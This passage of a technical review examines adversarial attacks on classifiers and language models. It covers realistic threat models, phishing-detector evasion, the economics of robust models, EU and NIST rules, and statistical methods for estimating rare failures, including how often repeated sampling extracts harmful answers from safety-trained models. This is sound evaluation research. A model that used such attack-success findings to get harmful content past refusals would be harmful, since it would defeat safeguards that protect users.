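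| No limit | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the boxing example, viewers will put up with cropping, a border or footage filmed off a television screen, so the pirate doesn't need to keep the changes small. A spammer can write a new message and has no original to stay close to. Smaller changes may help an attacker avoid notice for longer, but the attacker can make bigger ones if those fail.

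The usual robustness test gives the attacker a random test image and a fixed limit on how much they can change it. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences, many of which cited security as their motivation. They could not find a real product for which an attacker would need the change to be undetectable. They call their scenarios sketches, and their search dates from 2018, so their findings do not prove that no such case exists.

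Gilmer and colleagues use the stop sign as their main example of a poor fit. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs also fall over in the wind, and some intersections lack signs they should have, so a safe self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway. They doubt that a classifier more robust to small changes would be an improvement if it misread more unaltered signs.

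The defender's task also depends on who moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. In most defence papers, the defender moves first and must publish a classifier that will withstand every later attack. Spam filtering falls between these cases because both sides keep adapting.

### What attackers have done

Evidence about real attacks is scarce. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

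Apruzzese and colleagues then looked at a commercial detector of phishing websites, which are fake pages that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, so human experts had to check them. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades. Most of the detector's failures came from what they call "natural" changes, which its developers could not have predicted.

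This sample could easily have missed gradient attacks. It contains only pages near the detector's decision boundary, and a good gradient attack would push a page well past that boundary. The detector would then confidently classify the page as harmless, and no expert would look at it. Incident databases also depend on someone noticing the cause of an error. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, repeats their finding but adds no new evidence on the question. It argues that outsiders can neither read such a system's gradients nor easily query it.

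A 2021 contest gives some idea of how skilled people work when they can choose their method. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last of the leading teams to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Counting queries therefore left out the time an attack takes, which matters to criminals. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

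Real attackers also face defenses beyond the classifier. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on sending many queries. The system also delays its response and combines evidence from several layers, so a spammer may not learn which message caused a block. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query-only attacks work less well on commercial cloud services than research papers suggest.

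### Whether robustness is worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should look for cheaper protection before they train a robust model. They compare the cost of errors with and without one. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, a robust model is less accurate by *z*, and a share *p* of inputs are attacks. Suppose also that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacks add no errors to the robust one, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth having only if

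$$z<pA.$$

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does worse overall. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.92 points for CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. Even the 0.95-point limit is too generous, because it assumes that robust models resist every attack, and the best ones do not.

The result changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error, as it may for a bank. If it costs 10 times as much, the same calculation allows a loss of about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues accept that such differences can justify a robust model, but they judged, rather than measured, how likely and how costly each type of attack is.

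Raff and colleagues also examined eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. In several, the attacker had an easier route to the same goal, or only academics had carried out the attack. In one actual crime, fraudsters used stolen photographs and fake video to pass a Chinese government tax system's face recognition, and obtained $77 million. The researchers would have added a second check, such as a cryptographic key issued in person. But for one malware detector, they saw few alternatives to a more robust model. The detector was sold to the public, so anyone could take it apart and find which strings of text made a malicious file look harmless.

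Raff and colleagues want researchers to build benchmarks with threat models that are closer to real use and cover the whole system, not just the model. They advise governments, banks and model suppliers to work on robustness now. They say other companies should plan for it, because better conventional security will eventually make the model the easiest part to attack.

### The easy case and the harder one

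Defenders of small-change tests reply that a model that fails the easy case shouldn't be trusted in the harder one. More precisely, if a real attacker can make every change within the budget and others besides, accuracy under that attacker's best attack can't be higher than robust accuracy. A low score therefore means that an attacker who can submit image files, and has enough access or time to search, can reduce accuracy at least that far. A high score doesn't show that the model will withstand such an attacker, who may use a larger change.

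The argument is weaker where the attacker can't make the small changes. Someone using stickers can't control each pixel that a moving camera will record, and a malware author can't alter a file's features freely without breaking the program. Training a classifier to pass the easy test can also make it worse at something that matters more. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy in fog, which would be a bad tradeoff for a car that drives in fog more often than it is attacked.

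Raff and colleagues argue that the research would matter even if nobody ever attacked a deployed model this way, because such failures would still raise questions about what the model has learned and why users should trust it. This is a reason to study small changes, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". These measures can include safeguards around the model as well as changes to it. The article sets no perturbation budget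 or minimum robust accuracy.

The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

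The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). For models that classify or predict, it distinguishes evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples, from poisoning attacks on the training process and privacy attacks that extract information. It also sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The guide defines common terms and describes known defences and their limits, but it sets no pass mark, so a company can use its terminology and still choose to test its classifier against an attacker that the classifier will withstand.

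## From attack success to a failure rate in use

A successful attack proves that a classifier makes at least one error. How often the classifier fails in use also depends on how many of its inputs come from attackers, and a failure matters more when it does more harm.

### Mixing ordinary and attacked inputs

Let *a* be the share of inputs that an attacker has chosen or altered, *e*₀ the classifier's error rate on the other inputs and *e*₁ its error rate on the attacked ones. Its error rate in use is then

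$$e=(1-a)\,e_0+a\,e_1.$$

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2% of ordinary inputs and 60% of attacked inputs. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the overall error rate is 0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 60%, or about 2.06%. If half of the inputs are attacks, it is 31%. A spam filter, which receives many messages from people trying to get past it, is closer to the second case than a program that sorts family photographs is.

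When one input in 1,000 is an attack, attacks cause about 3% of the errors. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, attacks cause about 75% of the total harm.

Robustness tests don't measure *e*₁ directly, because real attackers may have more freedom than the test allows, or less access and skill. The share *a* can also change, because attackers who discover that a method works will use it more. Last year's share may be far too low once a weakness is widely known.

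### More than one attempt

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, the same formula as for false traffic signs. With *q* = 1%, this is 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Attackers who each make 100 attempts would average one success, but only 63% of them would succeed at all, because some would succeed several times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) confuses the average with the chance of at least one success in its example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day, but about 37% of days would have none.

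The simple formula fails when attempts are not independent. Most classifiers always give the same answer to the same image, so sending it again doesn't help. Even with different alterations, some images may be easy to attack and others impossible. If attacks always succeed on 1% of images and never on the rest, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries 100 times on one image still has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure, as in the query-only attacks, can do much better than the formula predicts.

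Angell and colleagues show how uneven the chances can be. They gave 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most probable next word, and then 10,000 answers with random word choices:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
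| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most requests to Olmo never got a harmful answer, though practically all would have within 10,000 attempts if every attempt had a 0.3% chance of success. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one response but not after 10,000, so a comparison of models can depend on how many attempts an attacker has.

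Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter because there were so many answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would be counted in the last column without any real failure. The result for Olmo shows that the judge made this mistake less often on Olmo's answers, though its error rate may differ between models.

### What a run without failures shows

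Suppose a classifier makes no errors on *n* inputs drawn at random. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, then, 10,000 trials without an error mean an error rate of at most 0.03%. For any one request that got no harmful answer from Olmo in 10,000 attempts, the chance of a harmful answer is likewise probably below 0.03% per attempt.

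Confirming a very low error rate requires a huge number of trials. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs one time in a billion. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion takes 3 billion trials with no failures.

The bound applies only to the population that supplied the trials. Ten thousand correctly classified emails from before an attack began give a bound on *e*₀ but not on *e*₁. If no input is more than *M* times as likely in a new population, the error rate can rise at most *M*-fold, so with *M* = 10 the bound of 0.03% becomes 0.3%. But an attacker who has found one failing input can send it every time, which makes *M* very large.

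A search that finds no errors gives no such bound, even after 10,000 attempts. An attack program's attempts are not a random sample of the inputs in use, and each depends on earlier ones. To conclude anything from the failed search, the evaluator needs an estimate of *s*, the chance that the search would find an error if there were one. If π is the probability of an error before the search, the probability after a failed search is

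$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{1-\pi s}.$$

Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that an image has an adversarial example within the budget. The original attack on the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence found 60% of the errors that Zhang and colleagues planted. If it is as good at finding natural errors, its failure to find one lowers the probability only from 90% to 78%. Failure by a search that finds 99% of errors would lower it to about 8%. These are probabilities that an error exists, and they don't measure how often users would encounter it.

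*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* nevertheless argues that if a powerful adversary can't make a system misbehave, this is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. That is reasonable if *s* is close to 1 and the randomness stays within the changes the adversary could make. A certificate removes the doubt about the search, but it doesn't cover larger changes.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

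*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several methods of estimating failure rates that are too low for random testing to measure. The methods were tested on three small language models. Each model reads a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the next one from a vocabulary of 48,262, so it is in effect a classifier with one class per token. The "failure" was the choice of one particular token.

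Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of input, such as random Python tokens or Spanish words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to measure how often it output each token. They usually picked 256 tokens at random from those with a frequency between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then used each estimation method to estimate these frequencies from only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of the tokens to appear even once.

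Importance sampling draws inputs from a different population *Q*, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the change. If *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of input *x* in the usual population and the new one,

$$\text{failure rate}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ causes a failure}]\right].$$

For example, suppose one input in a million contains a certain rare word, and half of those inputs cause a failure. The failure rate is one in 2 million. An evaluator draws 1,000 inputs from a population in which half contain the word, and about 250 of them fail. Each failure counts as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, because such inputs are 500,000 times as common as usual. The estimate is 250 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in 2 million, which matches the true rate. But if another rare word also causes failures and the new population seldom includes it, the evaluator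 will probably miss those failures and underestimate the rate.

Wu and Hilton built the new population by using the model's gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score. One version adjusts the probability of each token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

Activation extrapolation can estimate a failure rate without a failing input. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition, records the network's internal activity just before the final step for each of the 65,000 random inputs. It splits each record into two parts, pairs every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the 4.3 billion combinations would produce the target token. Suppose a failure needs an unusual value in both parts, and each of these values occurs once in 10,000 inputs.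 The evaluator will see about 6.6 of each on average, which make about 43 failing combinations, or one in 100 million.

That answer is correct only if the two parts are independent. The true rate is one in 10,000 if the unusual values always occur together and zero if they never do. The method chooses the parts to be uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other, especially at their extremes. More samples improved the method only up to a point, and Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

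The table gives the typical error as a factor, converted from their average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A value of 5 means that estimates were typically five times too high or too low:

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, tokens adjusted separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
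| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling was more accurate, and the random walk did best on the largest model, where tokens are more likely to interact. The rarest tokens appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so the frequencies used as ground truth for them are uncertain by about half.

These errors are smaller than a developer should expect in practice. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero, which can't be scored on this scale. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't know any true frequencies. They reran the comparison without the adjustment, using a score that stays finite for estimates of zero. Importance sampling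 often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high, mostly for those tokens too.

Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches the failure in stages. It keeps the internal activity patterns that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the patterns survive each of eight rounds, the estimated rate is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the 2-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation did best because it tended to overestimate. A developer who worries more about missing a danger than raising a false alarm might therefore prefer the less accurate method. The staged method also relies on an assumption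 about how activity patterns vary, which the researchers blame for some of its severe underestimates.

Importance sampling can also be applied to a model's answers. To estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request, Angell and colleagues alter its internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This check is weak for the rarest failures, because a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear only about once in the 10,000 plain samples they used for comparison. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

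Although importance sampling did better in these tests, it doesn't work when the search can't find a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input that gives one chosen output is infeasible, but treating the bits as random gives that output a probability of about one in 2²⁵⁶. A method that doesn't need to find a failing input could also help make a model safer. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, since both use failing inputs as training data, whereas training it to lower an estimate from activation extrapolation might remove failures that no attack can find.

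The tests by Wu and Hilton and by Parulekar and Liu cover only very small models, single-token failures and inputs whose tokens are independent, unlike those in real text. Angell and colleagues tested larger models and complete answers, but they used importance sampling to estimate the risk of one fixed request at a time, not the failure rate over all the inputs a model receives in use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

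Another approach uses near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test query the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer. Even if no query has produced one yet, some come closer than others. They convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

and assume that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger number of queries.

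For instance, suppose the line gives a score of −2 (a probability of 0.06%) for the riskiest query in 100 and −1.5 (1.1%) for the riskiest in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is −0.5, or a probability of 19%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For four models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

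The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the forecasts are usually fairly good but sometimes very wrong, and a developer can't tell which from the forecast alone.

The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the riskiest test queries resemble the riskiest ones in use. It also assumes that users don't adapt their queries to the model, so it does not cover most attackers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models tested, even though the sample and the larger set came from the same collection.

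Schwarzer and Niekum show that forecasts can be badly wrong in this direction when the sample lacks a rare kind of query. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably not include one, but 10 billion prompts in use will include about 100. If the test queries contain no hint of this danger, no method of extrapolation can predict it. They therefore propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in two artificial tasks. For one small language model on the toxic prompts, the median reduction was a factor of 3.3.

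### What the tests are for when nobody attacks

With no attackers, *a* is zero and *e*₁ drops out of the error rate in use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* still gives three reasons for adversarial tests: to defend against real attackers, to test the worst case, and to measure progress towards human abilities. Only the first depends on there being attackers, and the paper questions whether anyone has much financial reason to attack self-driving cars.

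Worst-case testing is easiest to justify when a system is used very often and a single failure would be intolerable. A system that fails once in a billion uses would fail about ten times in 10 billion, and random tests would almost certainly miss the problem beforehand. A search for failures might find it. But Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare to occur in use, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs. A developer who finds a failure this way has a reason to investigate and perhaps repair it, but still needs an estimate of its frequency to decide how urgent the repair is.

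Robust accuracy, as a measure of progress, reveals a difference between people and networks that clean accuracy hides. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that small changes can lower a network's accuracy from better than human to no better than guessing. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied are probably part of the reason. Relying on these patterns could cause errors even without an attacker if they stop predicting the class when the camera or location changes. But they do predict the class in ordinary test photographs, so they are wrong only by comparison with human vision. Taori and colleagues also found that adversarial training, which makes networks rely on the patterns less, gave little or no extra accuracy on most newly collected photographs. Adversarial tests are therefore good at showing that a network sees differently from people, but this difference has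 so far been a poor predictor of failures in new conditions.

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment", where alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match human values and intentions. In both problems, developers want good behaviour on far more possible inputs than they can check. Image classifiers still fail on adversarial examples after more than a decade of research, so the researchers suspect that aligning more general systems may be even harder. They hope that solutions for classifiers will carry over.

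The comparison is useful as a warning, because in both cases a good record on ordinary inputs is weak evidence about performance on deliberately chosen ones. There is less support for the hope that solutions will carry over. The experiments measure how image networks respond to pictures, and none of them tests whether a more robust network leads to a better-aligned system. The problems also differ, because people usually agree on the label of a photograph but often disagree about what an AI system should do. Even a system that understood every input correctly could pursue an aim that its developers didn't intend.

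The main objection to all these purposes is that average performance matters more to most users. Raff and colleagues' calculation supports this objection when attacks are rare and all errors are about equally harmful, even if the robust model resists every attack. The objection is stronger if some attacks still succeed. For example, the classifier above has error rates of 2% on ordinary inputs and 60% on attacked ones. A robust version with rates of 5% and 30% would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 9% of inputs were attacks.

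An average is less helpful to someone who depends on a single prediction. Balcan and colleagues argue that users also need to know which individual predictions they can trust, and they study classifiers that either guarantee an answer or decline to. Suppose a classifier must label numbers as "low" or "high" according to an unknown cut-off. In the training data, every number up to 3 is low and every number from 5 up is high. The cut-off must lie between 3 and 5, so the classifier can guarantee its answer for 2 or 7 but not for 4. If it sees a 7 that an attacker has moved by less than 2, it can also guarantee that the original number was high.

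Unlike an ordinary certificate, this guarantee also ensures that the label is correct. But it depends on knowing that the true rule is a cut-off. For photographs, nobody knows a set of rules that is sure to contain the true one and is small enough to determine the correct labels of many photographs.
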